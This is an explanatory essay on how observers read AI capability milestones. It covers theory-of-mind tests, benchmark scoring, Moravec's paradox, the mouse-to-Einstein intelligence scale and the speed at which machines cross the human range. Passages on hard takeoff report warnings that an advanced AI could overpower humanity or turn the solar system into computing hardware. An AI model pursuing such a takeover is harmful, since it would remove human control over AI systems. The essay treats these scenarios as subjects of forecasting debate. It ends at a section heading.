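# How observers interpret AI capability milestones on the path to human-level performance

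## What a milestone can and cannot tell an observer

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no agreed measure of overall progress, so people tend to judge it by milestones, which are results they treat as markers of progress towards human-level AI. Examples include a program beating the world chess champion and a chatbot doing as well as young children on a psychological test. Human-level AI, which many now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ. Observers use milestones to infer what AI systems can do, how far they are from human level and how fast they are getting there.

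Psychologists use false-belief tasks to find out when children understand that another person can believe something untrue. In one version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what the character thinks is inside. In another, somebody moves a cup from the table to the shelf while a character is out of the room, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave written tasks of this kind to eleven large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of the 40 tasks, about as many as six-year-old children solve.

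An observer could take four different things from this:

- GPT-4 can do false-belief tasks.
- GPT-4 has the general ability that the tasks stand for. Psychologists call it theory of mind: keeping track of what other people believe, want and feel.
- In this respect GPT-4 has about as far to go to reach an adult as a six-year-old has.
- Language models are improving very fast, since the oldest models in the study solved no tasks at all.

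Each conclusion depends on an assumption that the score does not establish. Because these assumptions differ, one conclusion can be right while another is wrong.

### What each conclusion assumes

People who say that a system can do a task assume that it would succeed again. Kosinski took some care to check this. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three control stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four, and a model got credit only if it solved all eight.

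A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Most benchmarks use a lenient rule that counts right answers on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured what this rule leaves out. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the average fell to 86%. If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen answers right in only about 61% of the groups. The errors therefore cluster, with the models dependable on most questions and repeatedly wrong on a few, and a single-try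 score doesn't show which ones.

Inferring a general ability from success at a task assumes what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is named after. This inference is often safe for people because one human skill tends to predict similar skills, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out, and because the makers of human tests could assume that nobody taking them had memorised large portions of the internet.

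In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) show that passing a test does not necessarily mean having the ability it is meant to measure. In the mirror test, a child or an animal passes by touching a mark on its own forehead after seeing it in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but observers would not have to conclude that it recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for children.

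Language models are a long way from that robot, but there is some evidence that they have the same problem. In 2023 Tomer Ullman altered the stories slightly to remove the false belief, for instance by making the bag see-through so that the label no longer misleads anyone. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, passed many of the original stories but failed the altered ones. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found components that track any mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. The same components respond to out-of-date photographs, which involve no beliefs. This finding is narrower than "the model has theory of mind", but it weakens that claim less than a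 memorised answer would, because noticing such a mismatch is a real part of the task and the experiment does not rule out further processing specific to beliefs.

Hu and colleagues think the two camps in this dispute are partly answering different questions. Researchers who credit models with theory of mind mostly check whether the models' answers match people's, while those who deny it mostly check whether the models reach their answers the way people do, so both can be right. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend following animal researchers, who rule out simpler explanations, such as learned association, one at a time and build a case from several kinds of evidence.

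The conclusion about distance from human-level performance depends on the human baseline, the human score an AI's score is compared with. That baseline depends on which people the researchers tested and how. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving abstract visual puzzles, describes its averages as what paid online workers typically manage at a given pay rate, not as a universal estimate of human ability. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for GPT-4. Kosinski's comparison put it level with six-year-olds. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists another study in which it beat children aged seven to ten on simple false-belief tasks. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which had 1,907 human participants, it did as well as people or better.

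AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find easy. Even if the baseline were beyond dispute, then, ability would not lie along a single line, and a system that matches a six-year-old on one test may not have a six-year-old's other abilities or develop as a child does. Kelly and colleagues contrast a miscount of coffee mugs with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Their benchmark shows that very capable models still fail at some easy tasks, but it cannot show how common these failures are, because they kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed and on which failure would look absurd.

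Speed is the least reliable of the four, because it needs at least two measurements and a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), an early version of the study, compared models with children of different ages. A GPT-3 model from May 2020 solved about 40% of the tasks, like children of three and a half, and one from January 2022 solved 70%, like six-year-olds. A third, from November 2022, solved 93%, like nine-year-olds, according to the 2026 survey. An observer who read these results as growth would conclude that the models had developed as much in two and a half years as a child does in five and a half.

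The 2024 version used newly written tasks and required a model to solve all eight stories in a task to get credit for it. The November 2022 model now scored 20%, and GPT-4, in its June 2023 form, matched the six-year-olds. GPT-4 still beat its predecessors, so there was real progress, but how fast it looked depended on the scoring. The all-or-nothing rule also distorts the results. If errors were independent, a model would need about 82% accuracy on each story to score 20% and about 96% to score 75%, so a moderate gain in stories solved would look like a leap in tasks solved.

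### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is its underlying knowledge or capacity. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone comparing people with machines needs this distinction, and borrows examples from the study of infants and animals.

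Babies know that things fall, even though they drop their favourite toys with no apparent thought for gravity. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones. They had lacked the motor control to show what they knew. Sometimes the subject still fails when the test is fairer. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak English, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar, which made it much more plausible that chimpanzees lack the competence itself.

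The same reasoning applies to machines. Image-recognition programs once labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone showed people the noise images and gave them a choice of labels from that list, people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. The programs' answers therefore don't prove, as they first seemed to, that the programs saw nothing as people do.

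Performance can also overstate or understate a model's ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. It argues that researchers studying language models nearly always consider the first possibility and seldom the second. GPT-4 is an example of the second. In the study with 1,907 participants, it did poorly at recognising a faux pas, a remark that offends because the speaker does not know something. Follow-up tests traced the failure to extreme caution about committing to a conclusion, not to an inability to infer what the speaker knew. The test format can also hide an ability. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that cannot answer in the form a false-belief test requires may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

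*Just aware enough* (2026) adopts Harding and Sharadin's definition, by which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and would do so for reasons other than coincidence. This excludes passes due to memorisation or luck, but still counts a model as capable if it failed because of a clumsy format. Which conditions are appropriate is a matter of judgement, and much of the argument over particular milestones is about this.

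### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to bring computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard or even impossible to match "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. It is close to the reverse of what many observers assume when they use milestones to judge how far machines are from human-level performance, which is that machines will acquire abilities in roughly the order children do, with the simple ones first.

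Moravec's paradox is a paradox only for someone who assumes that what is easy or hard for people is easy or hard for an AI. Every adult who plays checkers learned to see and walk first, so a good human player can certainly find the board and pick up a piece. A program that plays just as well may be able to do neither. An observer therefore cannot infer that a machine has a toddler's skills because it has an adult's. Nor is it safe to wait for machines to master the toddler's skills before expecting the adult's, which may well come first.

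Moravec's explanation was that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine sensing and movement, which is why they feel effortless, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent, "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and not intrinsically very hard. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects both the explanation and the pattern in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He says that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks, and that the familiar examples come from a biased one. Researchers are bored by tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and serious researchers avoid those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, because they yield so little. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks will appear to show an inverse relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, whether or not one exists.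 He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed it around 2012.

This objection counts against the paradox as a forecasting rule, but not against the weaker claim in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) that difficulty for humans is at best weakly correlated with difficulty for AI. For example, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. The weaker claim is enough to make an AI's success at tasks people find hard, or its failure at tasks they find easy, a poor guide to what it will do next.

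In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec still ranked machines by comparing them with stages of animal evolution. He put the best computer-controlled robots of the day level with the simpler invertebrates, and expected that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the following decade would make reptile-like sensing and movement possible.

### The AI effect and the ELIZA effect

Observers can misjudge a milestone in two opposite directions. One such error is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as real intelligence, or as essential to being human, once machines have it. The AI historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system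 works, they tend to regard it as just computation.

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling based only on its output. The name comes from a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. If a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program returned the statement as a question. Weizenbaum was dismayed to find that users attributed understanding to the program and confided in it. People can do this even when they know they are talking to a simple program.

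Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, treats the AI effect and the ELIZA effect as ends of one spectrum, because in both cases people measure any intelligence against their intuitive picture of human intelligence. He defines the AI effect as denying intelligence to a system that behaves intelligently, and the ELIZA effect as granting it to one that does not. These definitions are easy to apply to a champion checkers program or to ELIZA, but harder to apply when people dispute what the behaviour shows, as with GPT-4 and the false-belief tasks. Kosinski's controversial conclusion was that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tasks do not measure it. A critic who now says that the tasks never measured it in machines may be moving the goalposts, or may have learned something about the test. The timing of the objection is not enough to settle which, since a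 flaw in a test often becomes apparent only when something unusual passes it. It helps to ask whether the objection predicts a failure that others can test for, as Ullman did by altering the stories.

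## The scale that runs from mouse to Einstein

Comparing a chatbot with six-year-olds, or a robot with an invertebrate, places machines on a single scale of intelligence with animals and people. An AI system moves up this scale as it improves. Observers who think this way also need some idea of how far apart different minds are on the scale. If a machine has just passed the chimpanzee, the time left before it passes every human depends on how much of the scale humans span.

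Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that people misjudge the distances between levels of intelligence. Their everyday scale runs from "Village Idiot" to Einstein because they only deal socially with other people. The scale he thought relevant to AI places mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end and continues to the right. He wrote that Einstein may have had a few minor genetic advantages over the village idiot, but that their brains have almost the same design and a chimp couldn't tell the difference between them.

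Other writers turned the drawing into a warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar scale in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Tim Urban's 2015 cartoons brought it to a larger audience. In the common version of the warning, observers place mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein at roughly equal intervals, although the last two are very close together. They will watch AI reach the level of a mouse and then of a chimp, find it harmless, and expect plenty of notice before it gets any further. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this with dates in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030, most people would expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's spacing, it might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

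### Distance and time

This warning makes two claims. The first is about distance, that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on the scale, and the second is about time, that AI will get from one to the other quickly. Much of the later argument arises because people often treat the two as the same claim.

Even the distances are less definite than the drawing suggests. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second scale, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Anna Salamon suggested a reason for such disagreements in the 2008 comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay appeared. A scale could measure either the design effort needed to build a mind or how much that mind can accomplish. She thought the gap between chimps and people obviously dwarfs the gaps among people in design effort, because the genetic differences took immensely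 longer to evolve, but that this is less obvious for accomplishment. A chimp and a village idiot have made about the same number of discoveries in physics, so a scale based on accomplishment could put the two side by side and Einstein far away.

Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his critics thought. He wanted to measure whatever in a brain produces accomplishments, rather than the accomplishments themselves, because those depend on circumstances. If someone locked one of two identical Einsteins in an asylum and let the other do physics, the physicist would look far more intelligent when judged by accomplishments. Wanting to measure the underlying ability seems reasonable, but nobody has a unit for it, so it is hard to say what "close together" means.

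Converting distance on the scale into time requires a further assumption about speed. Alexander uses an invented "zoological IQ" to illustrate this. Suppose mice score 10, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, and an AI project starts from zero, reaches chimp level in five years and continues at the same 4 points a year. It then takes 7.5 years to get from the chimp to the village idiot and another 37.5 to reach Einstein. (Alexander says it could take "fifty more" years after the chimp, but at 4 points a year it would take 45.) If the village idiot instead scores 98 and Einstein 100, the same project takes 19.5 years to get from the chimp to the village idiot and half a year to cross the entire human range.

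With the speed held constant, the spacing determines whether the machine takes a few months or the length of a career to cross the human range. But an observer who is right about the spacing would still get the date wrong if they misjudged the growth. If the machine's score doubled every five years instead, it would cross the wide human range, from 50 to 200, in two doublings, or ten years.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

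Nobody can directly check how far apart the points on this scale are, but for some tasks there are records of how long machines took to get from one level to another. Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and likely course of AI, looked up when machines first performed like a human beginner and when they first matched or passed the best people.

| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner to top human level | Dates of the crossing |
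|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | 1957–2006 |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years | before 1987–2017 |
| Draughts (checkers) | about 4 years | about 38 years | about 1956–1994 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | about 0 years | 20 or 21 years | 1998–2018 |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | over 14 years | 3 years, from untrained to trained people | 2012–2015 |

On the face of it this is bad for the time claim. The dates are rough, though, and some are rougher than others.

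AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts from a 1957 program to which Moravec gave an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's score, apparently without citing a source. (Elo ratings rank players by their results against each other.) The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any person's rating up to 2020. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning a match does not establish a higher rating, and even if the crossing had ended then, it would have taken forty years. If the ratings are taken at face value, programs gained about 43 points a year inside the human range and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, so their rate of improvement changed little after they passed the best human players.

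In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could establish only that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987. The crossing ended in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Alexander had once used the same game as evidence of a sudden leap. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Both accounts are correct, because Go programs played at amateur level for decades and then passed the professionals within months. Anyone who watched only professional play saw something very like what Yudkowsky described.

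The draughts record is less clear. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* begins with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956 and ends with Chinook, which drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 before cancer forced him to withdraw. In between, IBM promoted a 1962 win over "a former Connecticut checkers champion" who did not win that title until 1966. In StarCraft, the starting point favors the machine, because the opponent built into the 1998 game had information that human players don't get. The end point is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) describes it as "high professional" level, while a table by Korzekwa (2020) lists it as superhuman.

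ImageNet is the exception, at three years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) sets the lower end of the range at the median performance of five people who tried the task, and the upper end at the performance of one expert annotator who had practised on the categories. The five had been recognising objects all their lives, and only the list of labels was new to them. The gap between them and the expert is probably much smaller than the gap between a first game of chess and the world championship, so some of the speed comes from the choice of end points.

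In four of the five cases, machines took decades to cross the human range. That is enough to reject the idea that they always cross it quickly, but the cases aren't a random sample of tasks. AI Impacts notes that the cases it knows best are board games, and that it had not properly looked into arithmetic, where computers overtook people very early. A reader of Alexander's post argued that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance of winning. Nobody has organised a human-versus-machine spreadsheet championship, for example, because the machine would win immediately. This resembles Narayanan's complaint about Moravec's paradox, and it has a similar consequence here, since people rarely write histories of the tasks where machines crossed the human range quickly.

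### Why the human range might be wide

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing, and Grace's figures bothered him. Human brains are nearly identical to one another compared with other animals' brains, so he wondered why AI should take decades to get from mediocre human performance to excellent human performance.

In AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, Grace argues that the similarity of human brains does not imply a narrow range of performance. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people who share a brain design will still differ a good deal in how well it works. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but this does not mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest cover a mile in about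 a quarter of the time that mediocre ones need.

Wide variation in human ability does not imply slow AI progress. Grace concludes that we can learn very little from this variation about how hard it is to improve a machine, because we should expect people to vary whatever the truth about intelligence. She does think the human range is wide. A third of the entrants in one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, scored nothing while somebody scored 100, and William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. She acknowledges that it is unclear how much of this comes from underlying ability and how much from training or other skills.

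Alexander thought the mutation explanation did not solve the main puzzle. The distance from a mouse to an average person still looked immeasurably greater than the distance from an average person to Einstein, so he tried other explanations.

Perhaps the brain is special-purpose hardware. Alexander imagined a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator for her homework, she has to build one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is very slow. People may play chess in the same way, on a brain made for swinging through trees. The worst players would then be close to the bottom of what is possible at chess, while the best would have found a way to use more of the machine. This fits the table rather well, because the first complete chess program already played at about beginner level, without first passing through a mouse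 stage. But the idea also implies that people should differ little at things the brain is built for, such as recognising objects and steering around them. Yet it seemed to Alexander in 2017 that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

Perhaps machines only seem to reach a human level because their strengths and weaknesses average out to something in the human range. A self-driving car of that time had faster reflexes than any person but was worse at handling ice or animals on the road. Alexander believed this explanation but found it odd that the average fell in the human range so often. The selection effect his reader described would explain at least part of that.

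He ended up wondering whether Yudkowsky's picture is wrong and the naive one right. Humans may be so far beyond other animals that someone could be much worse than Einstein and still better than a chimp, as in the wide version of the zoological IQ. He looked for evidence in the encephalisation quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for people. These figures fit either view. Chimps score five times as high as mice and people only three times as high as chimps, but in absolute terms chimps are 2 points above mice and people 5 points above chimps. He also compared brain sizes, which he rightly called a very weak proxy, and found that among 46 men the difference between the largest and smallest brains was about the same as that between the smallest and a chimp's.

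If the human range is wide, AI could still cross it either slowly or quickly. A machine improving at a steady rate would take a long time, but Alexander saw that progress could also be fast. If evolution made people so much more intelligent than chimps in so short a time, then intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger. A wide human range is therefore reassuring only if there is also evidence that progress along it will stay slow.

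### Yudkowsky's reassessment in 2025

In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the chart with the tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be "completely wrong". Yudkowsky partly agreed, replying that he had underestimated the distance "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he said the gap amounted to about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He added that this was one of the few places where his peers had offered a clear bet against him, and that he had won it.

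The concession confused some readers, who had taken the 2008 drawing to be about how much space lies above Einstein, which existing AI has no bearing on. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant he had been wrong about how long it would take to go from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

How large the error looks depends on the comparison. As a share of the journey, 7% is much nearer to the narrow version of the zoological IQ, where people occupy 2% of the line, than to the wide version, where they occupy 75%. In calendar time, the error looks much worse. Years earlier, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had expected a fast, local jump in AI capability at some point, and said that "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. One participant in the 2025 discussion, who used to work at MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, remembered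 the claim as being that AI would go from almost incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity in days, weeks or months. This participant thought that many of the predictions people made there made sense only on that reading. Another replied that those debates had mostly concerned AI far more advanced than any that existed, so there had not yet been much chance to test their claims.

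The 7% figure also makes the forecast look a little better than it was. The 75 years include long periods when few people worked on AI and their computers were extremely slow, and counting those periods makes any recent stretch look short. AI also had not yet matched Einstein in 2025, though one of Yudkowsky's defenders thought it might within a couple of years.

Several of those who replied attributed the pace to the way language models learn. A model starts out producing noise, and training on human writing takes it to something like human level within months. Because it learns from human writing, there is no reason for it to pause at the level of a mouse. Further progress is harder. The internet is full of text by ordinary people but contains comparatively little that shows how an exceptional mind works, and the alternative, letting the model learn by trial and error, takes more computing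 for each gain. On this view, AI stays near human level for a while because its training data come from humans, and the width of the human range has little to do with it.

The main objection was that nobody could find the slowdown. One measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It kept growing at least as fast after developers began to rely less on imitation. A defender of the imitation view replied that this measure compares successive models, each of which took new human research, whereas the argument was about what happens within a single training run. Another participant observed that the two sides may have agreed about the facts but had different time spans in mind.

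Programs took about 38 years to cross the human range in draughts and about 49 in chess. They did not learn from human writing, so imitation cannot be the general reason for slow crossings. But in October 2017 DeepMind presented a version of AlphaGo that had learned only by playing against itself. In one training run it went from random moves to winning 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie. Researchers had needed more than thirty years to make the same progress with earlier programs. Yudkowsky originally feared a general AI that would cross the human range in one such run. The five years he conceded in 2025 instead measure how long people take to cross it by building one model after another.

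One commenter made the more awkward reply that the chart remains untested, since language models may not be the kind of AI it was about. For example, they might know so much that they get by without being very intelligent, in which case they were never at the village idiot's level. That could be true. People do seem to need far fewer games than a program does to get better at chess, although another commenter pointed out that developers have had little reason to work on this while practice games are so easy to generate. But if only some future AI can test the chart's claim, that claim doesn't help observers interpret the AI that exists now.

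### From a cow to the Riemann hypothesis

In a 2015 essay, Alexander described how fast AI might advance if the people worried about its speed were right. In his scenario, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. He called this a hard takeoff. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its usual estimate. The hypothesis was already a stock example, and Bostrom had imagined an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware after somebody asks it for a proof.

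Few AI milestones are as well verified as the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026), he said he had found it "working with Claude", the company's AI model. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library, and several separately written programs had checked the proof itself.

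Alexander's scenario has not come true, though. AI was not at the level of a cow in October, and there is no ring around the sun. Anyone following the field had plenty of warning that AI was getting better at mathematics. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), a language model first settled a somewhat famous open problem in May, and in September OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026), from August, describes an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis itself. An unreleased version of Claude failed to prove it but raised the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis.

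Yet people who did follow the field were surprised. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who have outstanding prediction records, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. One event can't show that a 10% forecast was bad, but Tao's guess was 24 years too late, an error in the direction Yudkowsky warned about. The most famous problem was solved exactly six months after the somewhat famous one. This pattern looks a lot like the one in Go, where AI improved for a long time without impressing outsiders and then passed through the top of the human range very quickly.

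Some of the credit also belongs to a human expert, Alpöge, so the proof's place on the scale reflects what he and Claude did together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report in *Quanta Magazine* that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) relates Alpöge's own account, in which he chose the direction of the search, starting in an easier area of mathematics and moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude contributed a crucial suggestion near the end.

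Yudkowsky nonetheless took the news as an alarm. He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams thinks this could be right, but also that the ability behind the proof might not extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

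Proving the Riemann hypothesis was a sensible canary for anyone who believed in the single scale. A person who could do it would be near the top, and could be assumed to have every ability below that point. If a machine can reach that point in mathematics without the other abilities, the proof is much weaker evidence that it is close to overpowering anybody. A better reason to worry, which Williams also mentions, is that the work resembles the mathematical optimisation used to improve AI models. This reason does not depend on the scale, and an observer who worries about it should look at whether AI is speeding up AI research.

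GPT-4o in May 2024 and the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 do not mark the moments when AI reached the general level of the village idiot and of Einstein, and perhaps there were no such moments. GPT-4o already knew more facts than any professor, and the strongest models of late 2026 still miscount coffee mugs. If the two dates did mark those moments, the calculation that Yudkowsky began in 2025 would show that AI crossed the human range in two and a half years, far faster than in chess but far slower than overnight.

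### Whether there is a line at all

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that no single scale of intelligence exists. Intelligence has many dimensions, he wrote, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning; a squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which is more than most people could do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) develops the objection in more detail. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a wide range of goals and environments. Because there are so many possible goals and environments, anyone who wants a single score has to sort them into types, decide how much each type counts, and combine the results. One way of doing this might give a system a score of 3.56, but there will always be another,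 about as plausible, that gives a very different score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not deny that progress could be fast. They reject the linear picture's claim that intelligences can be ranked, a claim compatible with either slow growth or an explosion. But they argue that without a ranking, there is no quantity that could explode. A believer in the line might answer that a machine going from below human level to above it must pass through human level somewhere, even if its particular strengths differ from ours, just as every hiker who reaches a summit has passed the three-quarter mark by one path or another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that, in the case of intelligence, the mountain has no well-defined summit and no three-quarter mark.

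On one view, AI will be a "strange intelligence", with uneven abilities and occasional errors that hardly any person would make. One absurd mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, would then not show that a system is far below us, as it would if intelligence lay on a line. People fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a mind immune to them, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

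A defender of the mouse-to-Einstein argument can still save part of it. If one system does at least as well as another at everything, it ranks at least as high under any weighting of abilities. Few real pairs meet that standard, because even a squirrel does better than people at something, such as finding its nuts, but plenty come close. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". But these comparisons give only an order, and the argument also depends on distances. One can be sure that Einstein outranks the village idiot, who outranks the chimp, without knowing whether the village idiot is closer to Einstein or to the chimp.

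A defender of the scale might do better to give up the single line from mouse to Einstein and keep the argument about time. Yudkowsky's warning requires only an ability that matters, a level at which it looks harmless and a level at which it doesn't. The time between those levels can be measured in months, without a unit of intelligence. AI Impacts did much the same for chess. But the answer will differ for each ability, and a machine may be past the dangerous level in one while it is still laughably weak in another.

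If anything, that would make the warning harder to notice. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose criticism of the linear picture Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, thinks people who expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard. Yudkowsky feared the village-idiot stage would be too short to serve as a warning, and on Schneider's view it may never come.

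## Claims that a machine has, or lacks, the intelligence of a cat

On a single scale of intelligence, a cat would fall somewhere between a mouse and a chimp. In 2009, a supercomputer simulation led some journalists to report that a machine had overtaken the cat. Since 2024, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has argued that even the best language models are less intelligent than a cat. Both claims start from a count of the parts in a cat's brain.

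### Moravec's animal charts

The practice of comparing computers to animals owes much to Hans Moravec, who charted the computing power of machines beside that of nervous systems. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement about a million times over, ten times a second. A program of the time needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so it would have to run a billion instructions a second to match the retina. A human brain is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, so Moravec estimated that a computer would need 100 trillion instructions a second to match human behaviour. A cat's brain weighs roughly a fiftieth as much as a person's, so the same scaling would give about 2 trillion instructions a second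 for a cat.

Moravec expected cheap machines to reach his estimate of the human brain's computing power in the 2020s, and they roughly did. A leading gaming graphics card of 2022 performs about 80 trillion operations a second. That hardware doesn't have human abilities on its own, because the estimate describes what it could support with the right program. In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec also guessed when such programs would arrive. He expected robots with the abilities of a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a person around 2040. In 2020 no robot came close to a mouse's all-round competence, but GPT-3, an early large language model, was already writing passable essays.

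### IBM's cat-scale simulation

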